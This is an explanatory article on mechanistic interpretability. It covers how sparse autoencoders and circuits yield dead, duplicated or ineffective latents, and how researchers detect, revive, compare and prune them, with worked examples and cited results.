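# Redundant and Unused Features in Explanations of Neural Networks: How They Are Found, Tested and Judged

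## What duplicated and unneeded parts of an explanation are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a network by looking inside it. Their explanation is usually a list of internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour. These lists tend to be too long because some entries never do anything, some repeat other entries, and others do something that doesn't affect the behaviour. The excess can come from the method that produced the list, or from the network itself, which may do the same job more than once.

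### Features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation, and passes it on. A feature is a property that the network represents or uses internally, such as "this text is French". The term is hard to define, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions because none fully satisfied them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count a structure inside the network as a feature only if it predicts that a concept is present and also influences what the network does. Most methods assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, so that French text pushes the activation along one line. The survey describes this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

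A single neuron, meaning one number in the activation, can respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold very many more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network kept more of them, along directions that overlapped.

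*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each independently equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as $f_2$ is right whenever at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel, and the decoder wrongly outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error over the two features is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores only one feature. At $p = 0.01$, the shared code has an error of 0.0002 and the unshared one 0.01. The low error depends on discarding the negative part, because the best purely linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

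If networks do store features this way, inspecting individual neurons is not enough to list them all. Researchers need a tool that estimates the directions, and they must set the maximum number it can estimate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds another network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Write $a(x)$ for the activation on input $x$. An encoder turns it into nonnegative numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_m(x)$, and a decoder computes

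$$\hat a(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)\,d_j + b,$$

where each $d_j$ is a fixed direction and $b$ is a constant offset, the bias. One unit of the SAE, the pair of $h_j$ and $d_j$, is a latent. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and their number $m$ is its width. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. Training then minimises

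$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|a(x)-\hat a(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j(x)\Big].$$

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this activity penalty. Researchers usually fix each $d_j$ at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the activity penalty by shrinking every $h_j$ and lengthening $d_j$ to match, without switching off any latents. Other designs drop the activity penalty and keep only the $k$ largest $h_j$.

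This objective has no term for how the network later uses the activation, and no term that prevents two latents from duplicating each other. Researchers also choose the number of latents. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They took no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) does. A latent is something that the SAE learned, while a feature is a property of the network that a latent may or may not capture. Many papers use "feature" for both.

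### Circuits and ablation

A dictionary describes what a layer represents, while a circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections, offered as the explanation of how the network produces one behaviour. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, the components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform it at each position. Each adds its output to a shared running total, so it can affect everything downstream. A circuit's parts can also be single neurons or latents. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models with between 234 and 1,188 components each. In their main setting, they scored every component's influence on each example, kept the top 10 percent, and included in the circuit the components kept in at least half of the examples.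 Cutoffs like these help determine how many parts a circuit has, and so whether it is minimal, meaning free of unneeded parts.

Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what changes. The researcher sets the part's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. For a latent, this can mean subtracting $h_j(x)d_j$ from the activation $a(x)$ and running the remaining layers, $F$. The effect of the removal is then $F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$. Removing a circuit tests whether the behaviour needs it, and removing everything else tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Since any large removal does some damage, Li and Subramani compared removing a circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and kinds.

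### Three kinds of unneeded part

A dead latent is one that never fires, or that fires below a stated, very low rate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The count depends on how long the latents are observed, since some latents counted as dead in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial data, still fired occasionally. A latent can also fail to fire on a feature that its direction closely matches. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network with known features. The matching latent never fired in the feature's presence for 2 of 22 matched features when the SAE was well trained, and for 17 when it was degraded. The toy setting is an easy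 case, so these rates do not carry over to large models, but they show that a matching direction does not prove that a latent is active.

Other parts of an explanation duplicate one another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from an ideal in which latents and concepts correspond one to one. If the dictionary is wider than the number of concepts suitable for the layer, the surplus latents are either unused or represent a concept that another latent already covers. Whether two latents count as duplicates depends on whether one compares their directions or when they fire. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect synchrony but have orthogonal directions, even in dictionaries that reconstruct the activation exactly. Feature splitting, where a wider dictionary divides one latent's role among several,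 is a borderline case of duplication.

The remaining kind, a part that acts without affecting the behaviour, is the hardest to recognise. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and measured how far its score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. Removing a latent that responded to one particular name lowered this margin by 0.67 on average in sentences where that name was the answer. Removing 15 such latents together lowered the overall average only from 3.71 to 3.33, and GPT-2 still chose correctly 98.4 percent of the time. The paper attributes the small drop to redundant pathways in the network. However, each latent responded mainly to one name, so the average could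 also have stayed high if the answers to many test sentences were names that none of the removed latents responded to. In that case, the result would not be evidence of redundancy.

### Redundancy in the tool and in the network

A hypothetical network continues French text in French. In one layer, one detector responds to accented letters and writes along a direction $u$, and another responds to common words such as *le* and *est* and writes along a direction $v$. On an ordinary French sentence, each contributes a strength of 2, and later layers produce French once the total reaches 1. A researcher trains an SAE on this layer and finds three latents for French. Latent A follows the accent detector. Latents B and C both point along $v$ and fire on the same inputs, each at half the word detector's strength.

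The dictionary lists three French latents where the network has two detectors, and the behaviour on an ordinary sentence needs only one. The dictionary creates the duplication of B and C, since a single latent along $v$ with their combined strength would rebuild the same activation on every input. The training objective above does not discourage this duplication, because it penalizes two latents at strength 1 exactly as much as one at strength 2. The overlap between the accent detector and the word detector is in the network itself, so a better dictionary would not remove it. Merging the two would misdescribe a sentence like *le chat est noir*, which has no accents and activates only the word detector.

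Removing latents one at a time does not distinguish these cases. On the ordinary sentence, removing A leaves a total of 2 and removing B leaves 3, so the network still continues in French either way. It stops only when all three latents are removed. On *le chat est noir*, A is already inactive, so removing B and C is enough to stop it.

Any of the three kinds of unneeded part can arise on either side:

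| | The tool created it | The network contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | A fourth latent that no input activates | A neuron that outputs zero on every input |
| Repeats another | Latents B and C | The accent and word detectors, on sentences that set off both |
| Acts without affecting the behaviour | A latent that fires on French text only to correct small errors left by A, B and C | A detector whose output later layers ignore |

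Unused features can result from both the tool and the network it is applied to. An SAE design that worked well on GPT-2, for example, produced dead latents on AlphaFold3. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces these to the network's activations. When the activations are far from zero on average, latents that point away from that average are dead before training begins.

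There is good evidence that networks themselves contain redundancy, and some of it doesn't involve a dictionary. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) cites several studies that removed attention heads or whole layers with little loss in performance. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), a simple classifier given a random 20 percent of the neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, came within 5 percent of the accuracy of one given the whole layer. This shows that the information is present many times over, but not that the network uses every copy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines use, and found that removing a single unit that tracked the difference between function words and content words hardly changed a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to the many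 units that carry the same feature, and addresses it by removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Networks can also contain backup components, which take over a function only when the usual component is gone.

### What depends on the answer

When part of an explanation looks redundant, whether it is redundant, and on which inputs, is a factual question. Whether the explanation should mention a redundant part anyway is a matter of judgement. Folding C into B loses nothing. Leaving out the accent detector gives a shorter explanation that still predicts what the network does with *le chat est noir*, but predicts the wrong result for an ordinary French sentence once someone disables the word detector.

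People who edit models run into this problem. An engineer who wants the invented network to stop writing French, and disables only the accent detector, will see no change on ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism and confirming its effect does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate. The opposite mistake is to remove every part on the list. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Most of the listed parts were common to many tasks, so an edit aimed at one ability would damage the others.

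An incomplete list of features can lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that something is absent from a network. Barez and colleagues include verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need inspection of the internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An auditor who watches one latent for a forbidden property can safely ignore its exact duplicates. But if the network has a second detector that the latent does not follow, an inactive latent is very weak evidence that the property is absent.

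## Latents that never fire or fire without effect

An inactive latent is informative to an auditor only if it can fire. Many latents cannot, and identifying them requires defining what counts as "never" firing and choosing text to test them on.

### Detecting dead latents

Researchers run the network on a large sample of text and count the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which each latent's activation exceeds zero. Published cutoffs for calling a latent dead differ by orders of magnitude. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use 500,000 tokens. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses 32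 training steps of 1,024 inputs each, or 32,768 inputs, and a single step for toy models. Barez and colleagues instead use a minimum firing rate, giving 0.01 percent as an example and advising researchers to adapt it to the case. Under a 0.01 percent cutoff, a latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens is dead, although it would fire about 500 times in the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use.

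If a latent fires on each input independently with probability $p$, the chance that it stays silent over $N$ inputs is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. For three of these windows, the chance that a working latent looks dead is:

| Inputs observed | Fires once in 100,000 | Fires once in 1 million | Fires once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 72% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 500,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
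| 10 million | about 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

The true error is probably larger, because words on a rare subject cluster in a few documents. A latent for that subject won't fire on a sample that lacks those documents, however long the sample is. A short window does little harm during training, when it is only used to choose which latents receive extra help, but it is a poor basis for deleting latents.

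Whether a latent fires depends on the kind of text tested as well as the amount. A latent for French does not fire on an English sample, though it is needed for French text. If a latent fired during training but not in a later test, the test sample explains the difference. If it never fired during training, it probably learned little from the data, and any firing on new text is likely due to chance in its starting weights. A sensible check therefore uses text at least as varied as the training text.

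The training text also has gaps. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens and acknowledge that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. Braun and colleagues cite Anders and Bloom's finding that latents learned at one passage length did not carry over to longer passages.

### How latents die and how training revives them

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. When a latent's encoder produces a negative number, the SAE sets the latent to zero. Slightly different weights would still give zero, so the gradient is zero and the latent's weights receive no correction. The same is true of latents outside the top $k$ in SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations. If a latent is set to zero on every input, training on the reconstruction loss cannot make it fire again.

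Barez and colleagues list three ways latents can end up dead, meaning that they never fire. Their starting weights may point to a region that few activations occupy, a strong activity penalty may silence them early in training, or other latents may capture the common patterns first and leave them nothing to improve. The results of Braun and colleagues on GPT-2 small fit the second explanation. In ordinary SAEs with 46,080 latents on one layer, about 41,000 stayed alive under a weak penalty and about 18,000 under one five times as strong. The dead share rose from 11 to 61 percent, although the network and the number of latents in the SAE stayed the same. Higher learning rates also left fewer latents alive.

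A latent's direction is also learned more slowly under ordinary gradient steps when the latent is rarely active, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Their method, BeFOND, rescales each step by how much it changes the probabilities in their model of the data, and they prove that this gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, BeFOND's scores for detecting and editing concepts kept rising as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while those of standard SAEs largely levelled off. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit for rare features.

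There are several remedies for dead latents. Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, periodically gives dead latents new weights based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. A warm-up starts with a weak activity penalty and strengthens it gradually. Gao and colleagues start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and add an auxiliary loss. Let $e(x) = a(x) - \hat a(x)$ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Among the latents currently flagged as dead, let $D(x)$ be those with the largest encoder values $\tilde h_j(x)$ on this input, typically 512 of them. The auxiliary loss is

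$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \Big\|\,e(x) - \sum_{j \in D(x)} \tilde h_j(x)\, d_j \Big\|^2,$$

and it enters the total loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Because this term depends on the dead latents, gradients reach them again and move them towards whatever the live latents miss. It adds about 10 percent to the computation.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the combination of the auxiliary loss and the parallel start. Without either, up to 90 percent of latents died in a dictionary of 2 million for GPT-2 small. With both, 7 percent were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. Because the networks and dictionary sizes differ, the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of the two methods alone. Resampling can also be effective, since their comparison SAEs on GPT-2 small used it and had similarly few dead latents or fewer.

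Many of the commonly cited figures for dead latents are old. Barez and colleagues say that 10 to 50 percent of latents are dead in a poorly tuned SAE, but that range comes from 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 dictionary by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, leaving about 65 percent dead. The 2026 figure of 72 percent on AlphaFold3 shows that the problem persists on some networks. Barez and colleagues recommend publishing the share of dead latents in every SAE alongside its reconstruction error.

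### Latents that rebuild the activation but barely change the output

A revived latent can improve the reconstruction, but the network may not use the part of the activation that the latent reconstructs. Removing latent $j$ changes the SAE's error from $e$ to $e + h_j d_j$. Since $d_j$ has length one, the squared error rises by $h_j^2 + 2h_j\, e\cdot d_j$. If the error has no consistent component along $d_j$, the second term averages to about zero, and removing the latent raises the mean squared error by about $\mathbb E[h_j^2]$. Gao and colleagues use this quantity as a latent's importance, but it doesn't take later layers into account.

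Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 10 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and has no influence on later layers. The second is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and determines the next word. A latent for the first number has an importance of 50 and a latent for the second has an importance of 0.5, so an SAE with room for only one of them would keep the latent that has no influence on later layers.

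Braun and colleagues changed the training objective to avoid this. They replace the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and obtain a prediction $\hat y$ to compare with the network's normal prediction $y$. The SAE then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_j h_j(x),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because this end-to-end objective omits the reconstruction error, a latent that does not help to preserve the prediction only adds to the activity penalty. A second version adds the squared differences between later layers' activations with and without the SAE, to keep the computation close to its usual course.

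They compared three SAEs at the same layer of GPT-2 small. Each raised the network's prediction loss, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, by a similar amount above its normal 3.139:

| Objective | Active latents per token | Live latents in total | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
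| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60 percent fewer active latents than the ordinary SAE and 15 percent fewer latents in total. The version that also matched later layers needed 47 percent fewer active latents and 42 percent fewer in total. A larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably help the ordinary SAE. By automated scoring, the latents of the version that matched later layers were at least as easy to interpret as the ordinary SAE's. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

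The end-to-end objective can yield either fewer live latents or a smaller rise in prediction loss, depending on what the comparison holds fixed. When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs by the number of latents active at once, the end-to-end SAE at this layer had more live latents than the ordinary one (25,000 against 21,000) but raised the prediction loss by less than half as much.

An SAE can also preserve the network's output while changing how the network computes it. With the plain end-to-end SAE in place, later activations were much further from their normal values than with the ordinary SAE, and training from a new random initialization gave quite different latents. This suggests that many dictionaries produce the same predictions through different internal computations. The version that matches later layers largely avoided both problems, so it is the better candidate for explaining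 what the network normally does.

Reconstruction still has some value as a measure. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and prediction together, in a regular relationship. But what an SAE leaves out can matter a great deal. When they put their largest SAE into GPT-4, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

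Transcoders, a later approach that Barez and colleagues survey, predict an MLP block's output from its input, so they need no latents for information that the block receives but does not use. They are still trained to minimize squared error on the block's output, which can reward latents for information that later layers never use. Cross-layer transcoders, introduced in 2025, let each latent contribute to several later blocks. When they replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

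### Latents that fire on much of the text

Other latents look like training failures because they fire too often. An SAE is supposed to be sparse, but these latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and the examples that activate them rarely suggest a meaning. Some researchers have added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines whether dense latents, defined as those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, reflect something in the network.

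One experiment removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. The density therefore comes from the activations. This does not show that the network uses these directions, because a signal with no effect on later layers could also produce dense latents.

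Most of the latents that fire most often come in pairs. Sun and colleagues scored every two latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and kept each latent's highest score. The score is near 1 when the encoder directions and the decoder directions are both nearly identical or both nearly opposite, and in practice high scores came from opposite directions. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. A likely reason is that a latent cannot be negative, so the tool needs two latents to represent a single quantity in the network that can be positive or negative.

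Interventions gave some evidence that the network uses some dense latents. In one SAE, many dense latents point in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens, so they could be mistaken for latents that only help reconstruction. Sun and colleagues removed the activation's component along such directions and measured the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the network spreads probability over many tokens. Some removals changed the entropy much more than removing random latents did. These changes shrank when the researchers froze the normalisation step, which divides the activation by its overall size. A component that does not affect the scores directly can still increase that size, which shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. Other latents in the same group had almost no effect on the entropy.

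In middle layers, Sun and colleagues tested pairs of latents whose active member tended to switch when the subject of a passage changed. They pushed the activation towards one member while the model continued the passage, then asked a second language model which earlier phrases the continuation resembled. For one pair, 81.5 percent of the changes in the second model's judgement were in the intended direction. For the eleven best pairs, the second model found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. These latents may track whatever topic is current rather than one fixed meaning, although the researchers could not rule out that they track a general property that is hard to describe.

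Other groups of dense latents tracked a token's position in the text, promoted next tokens beginning with a particular letter, or distinguished content words from function words. The evidence for these groups is mostly correlational, so it does not show that the model uses them. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

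An SAE's settings can also make latents dense. Gao and colleagues allowed 512 latents to be active at a time on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and found many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret. A high firing rate alone is therefore not a reason to remove a latent.

### Grounds for removing a latent

Deleting a latent that never fired changes nothing on the test text. If the latent did not fire on $N$ independent tokens, its firing rate on other text of the same kind is below about $3/N$, with 95 percent confidence. This upper bound is 3 firings per 10 million tokens after a test on 10 million tokens, and 6 per million after a test on 500,000. Such rates are negligible for average performance but could matter to an auditor looking for a behaviour that a rare phrase triggers.

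If a latent adds little to reconstruction, that justifies dropping it from a compressed copy of the activations, but it is a weak reason to drop it from an explanation of behaviour, because a small activation can decide the output. Shi and colleagues make their stronger claims about a feature only when someone has intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour. They also cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score should therefore be compared with the score of such a baseline.

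A low effect on the output is the most relevant of the three grounds, but an average over all tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them. That average is the latent's firing rate multiplied by its mean effect when it fires. If a latent fires once in a million tokens and removing it raises the prediction loss by 5 each time, the average rise is 0.000005, far less than the 0.125 that the most accurate SAE in the table above adds to the loss with all its latents in place. To find out whether a rare latent matters, researchers have to measure its effect on the tokens where it fires. Even on those tokens, a small effect may only mean that another part of the network does the same job.

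## How to tell whether two latents are duplicates

If removing a latent changes little, another latent in the same dictionary may duplicate it. Two duplicates may point in the same direction, fire on the same inputs, or change the network's output in the same way. Researchers have a measure for each, and the same pair can score 1 on one measure and 0 on another.

### Three measures of sameness

Take two latents $j$ and $k$ from one SAE, or from two SAEs trained on the same layer, with directions of length one. The decoder cosine compares their directions:

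$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k.$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Computing it requires only the SAE's weights, not any text.

Co-activation compares when and how strongly the latents fire:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb E[h_j(x)\,h_k(x)]}{\big(\mathbb E[h_j(x)^2]\;\mathbb E[h_k(x)^2]\big)^{1/2}}.$$

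The cosine similarity between two latents' activations runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative. It is 0 when the latents never fire on the same input, and 1 when one latent's activation is always the same multiple of the other's.

Causal similarity compares what happens when each latent is gone. Let $e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$ be the change in the output when a researcher removes latent $j$. Then

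$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb E[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb E\|e_k\|^2}}.$$

This measure takes the most computation of the three, because the later layers have to run again for each latent removed. It is also undefined for a latent whose removal changes nothing. In the invented French network, removing any single latent still leaves the network continuing an ordinary sentence in French. A researcher who records only the language of the continuation would therefore get zero divided by zero, and would need a finer output, such as the scores of all possible next tokens.

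### How far the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree completely. In the first, every activation lies along a single direction $g$, so $a = zg$ with $z \ge 0$. The SAE has two latents along $g$, one that fires with strength $z$ when $z \le 2$ and another that fires with strength $z$ when $z > 2$. Together they reconstruct the activation exactly, but their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. In the second, $a = z(g_1 + g_2)$ with $g_1$ and $g_2$ orthogonal, and the SAE has one latent along each direction, both firing with strength $z$. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

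Trained dictionaries may contain few pairs of latents that have similar decoder directions but fire on different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how similarly the latents fired. By contrast, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a different SAE design, for vision models, whose dictionaries contained closely aligned directions, which is harmless as long as the latents do not fire on the same input.

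A latent's direction also only partly predicts its effect. In Bal's toy network, a latent's cosine with the true feature correlated at 0.66 with how specifically removing the latent affected that feature, so the cosine explained less than half of the variation. Some well-matched latents did not fire, because firing depends on the encoder.

Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other two measures under certain conditions. If a removal is small enough, the output changes almost in proportion to it, and $e_j(x) \approx -h_j(x)\,J(x)\,d_j$. Here $J(x)$, the Jacobian, is the matrix that gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. If $J$ is the same for every input, it comes out of the averages:

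$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx \frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]\,(Jd_j\cdot Jd_k)}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}\;\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|} = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

Causal similarity is then co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers transform them. This is exact if the later layers are together a fixed linear map plus a constant, but in a transformer they are not, because attention and normalisation depend on the input. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error from treating the removal of each latent as a small change. The bound grows with the curvature of $F$ and with the latents' activations, and it holds only if the curvature stays limited along the whole path from the normal activation to the activation without the latent. The formula is therefore most reliable for latents that fire weakly.

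Whether or not those conditions hold, two latents that never fire on the same input have a causal similarity of 0, because on every input at least one of them is inactive and removing it changes nothing.

The transformed cosine can differ greatly from the decoder cosine. Let $u$ and $v$ be directions at right angles, and let two latents point along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, rescaled to length one. Their decoder cosine is 0.98. If the later layers ignore $u$ and respond to $v$, removing one latent changes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other, so deleting one and strengthening the other to compensate makes the output worse. Latents at right angles can also have identical effects, if the later layers respond only to the component along the sum of their directions. These are constructed cases, and Suvorikova and colleagues did not measure how often they occur in trained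 networks.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in trained networks, whether direction reveals that one latent helps to produce another. They looked for cases in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where a latent already active before an MLP block and a latent in that block's output jointly predicted a latent in the activation after it. They removed the MLP latent and counted an effect as strong if the target latent moved by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88 percent of the 38,125 strong cases, neither of the two latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54 percent. A high cosine was still informative, since 70 percent of the effects were strong when the MLP latent's cosine with the target was at least 0.7, compared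 with 14.5 percent overall. These latents are not candidates for duplicates, but the result is a reason not to treat a low cosine as proof that two latents are causally unrelated.

### Copies and pieces

Suppose one SAE has a single latent for French, which fires with strength 2 on 400 tokens of a test text. Another SAE has four latents with the same decoder direction as that one, so the decoder cosine between any two of the five is 1. Each of the four fires with strength 2 on a different 100 of those tokens, say in news, fiction, recipes and legal documents. For the single latent and any one of the four, the products of the activations add up to 100 × 2 × 2 = 400. The squared activations add up to 1,600 for the single latent and 400 for the other, so their co-activation is 400/√(1,600 × 400) = 0.5. No two of the four fire together, so the co-activation between them is 0.

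True copies, like latents B and C in the French network, have the same direction and fire on the same tokens. The table compares them with the pieces, and also includes two latents whose directions are at right angles but which always fire together. The causal column assumes that the Jacobian is the same for every input.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
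| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The original and one of its four pieces | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two pieces | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right angles, always firing together | 0 | 1 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |

Decoder cosine finds both copies and pieces but cannot distinguish them. Co-activation can, though it also gives the highest score to the pair at right angles. Barez and colleagues recommend searching for duplicates by decoder cosine and using co-activation as supporting evidence, but in this example co-activation is the deciding evidence. Merging C into B loses nothing, whereas after deleting the recipe latent, the SAE no longer represents French in recipes. Merging the four pieces into one latent would not harm the reconstruction, but the dictionary would no longer distinguish recipes from news.

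The score of 0.5 comes from the equal division. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a piece with a share $s$ of the original latent's energy (mean squared activation, $\mathbb E[h^2]$) has a co-activation of $\sqrt{s}$ with the original. A piece therefore passes a cutoff of 0.7 only if it has at least 49 percent of the energy. If a latent is split into three or more equal pieces, none of them passes, so the latent appears to have no counterpart even though the pieces together contain everything it did.

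Some researchers count how often latents fire together, not how strongly. Work on hierarchies of latents uses coverage, the share of a specific latent's firings during which a more general latent also fires. In the example, the original latent covers each piece fully, but each piece covers only 25 percent of the original. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that full coverage can link latents with unrelated meanings. A latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", fully covered a latent for political words, such as "Republican", but fired only weakly on those words. Another latent, which had no apparent meaning and fired on 20 percent of tokens, fully covered most of the interpretable latents.

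Co-activation is less prone to this error. Suppose two latents each fire at constant strength, one on 20 percent of tokens and the other on 1 percent, all among those 20 percent. Coverage is then complete, but co-activation is only √(0.01/0.2), or about 0.22. Cao and colleagues keep coverage but also test direction. They train a simple classifier to recognise the inputs on which the more specific latent fires, and require both latents' decoder directions to align with the direction the classifier learned.

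### Matching two dictionaries

A researcher comparing whole dictionaries has to decide which latents to compare with each other. Latents can't be matched by their position in the list, because shuffling an SAE's latents makes its weights look different without changing what it computes, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

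Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE. Leask and colleagues used it, with decoder cosine similarity, to sort the latents of a wider SAE into those with a counterpart in a narrower one and those that were new. They chose the cutoff by adding latents to the narrower SAE one at a time. A new latent should improve the reconstruction, whereas one with a counterpart should worsen it because the same information is then added twice. On GPT-2 small, latents whose highest cosine similarity was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above tended to worsen it. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers set the cutoff at 0.4, so one set of SAEs may need a different cutoff from another.

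The narrower SAE lacked, for example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" that the wider SAE had. The highest cosine similarity between this latent and any latent in the narrower SAE was about 0.3. On inputs where the latent fired, reconstruction error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the narrower SAE and by 0.29 for the wider one.

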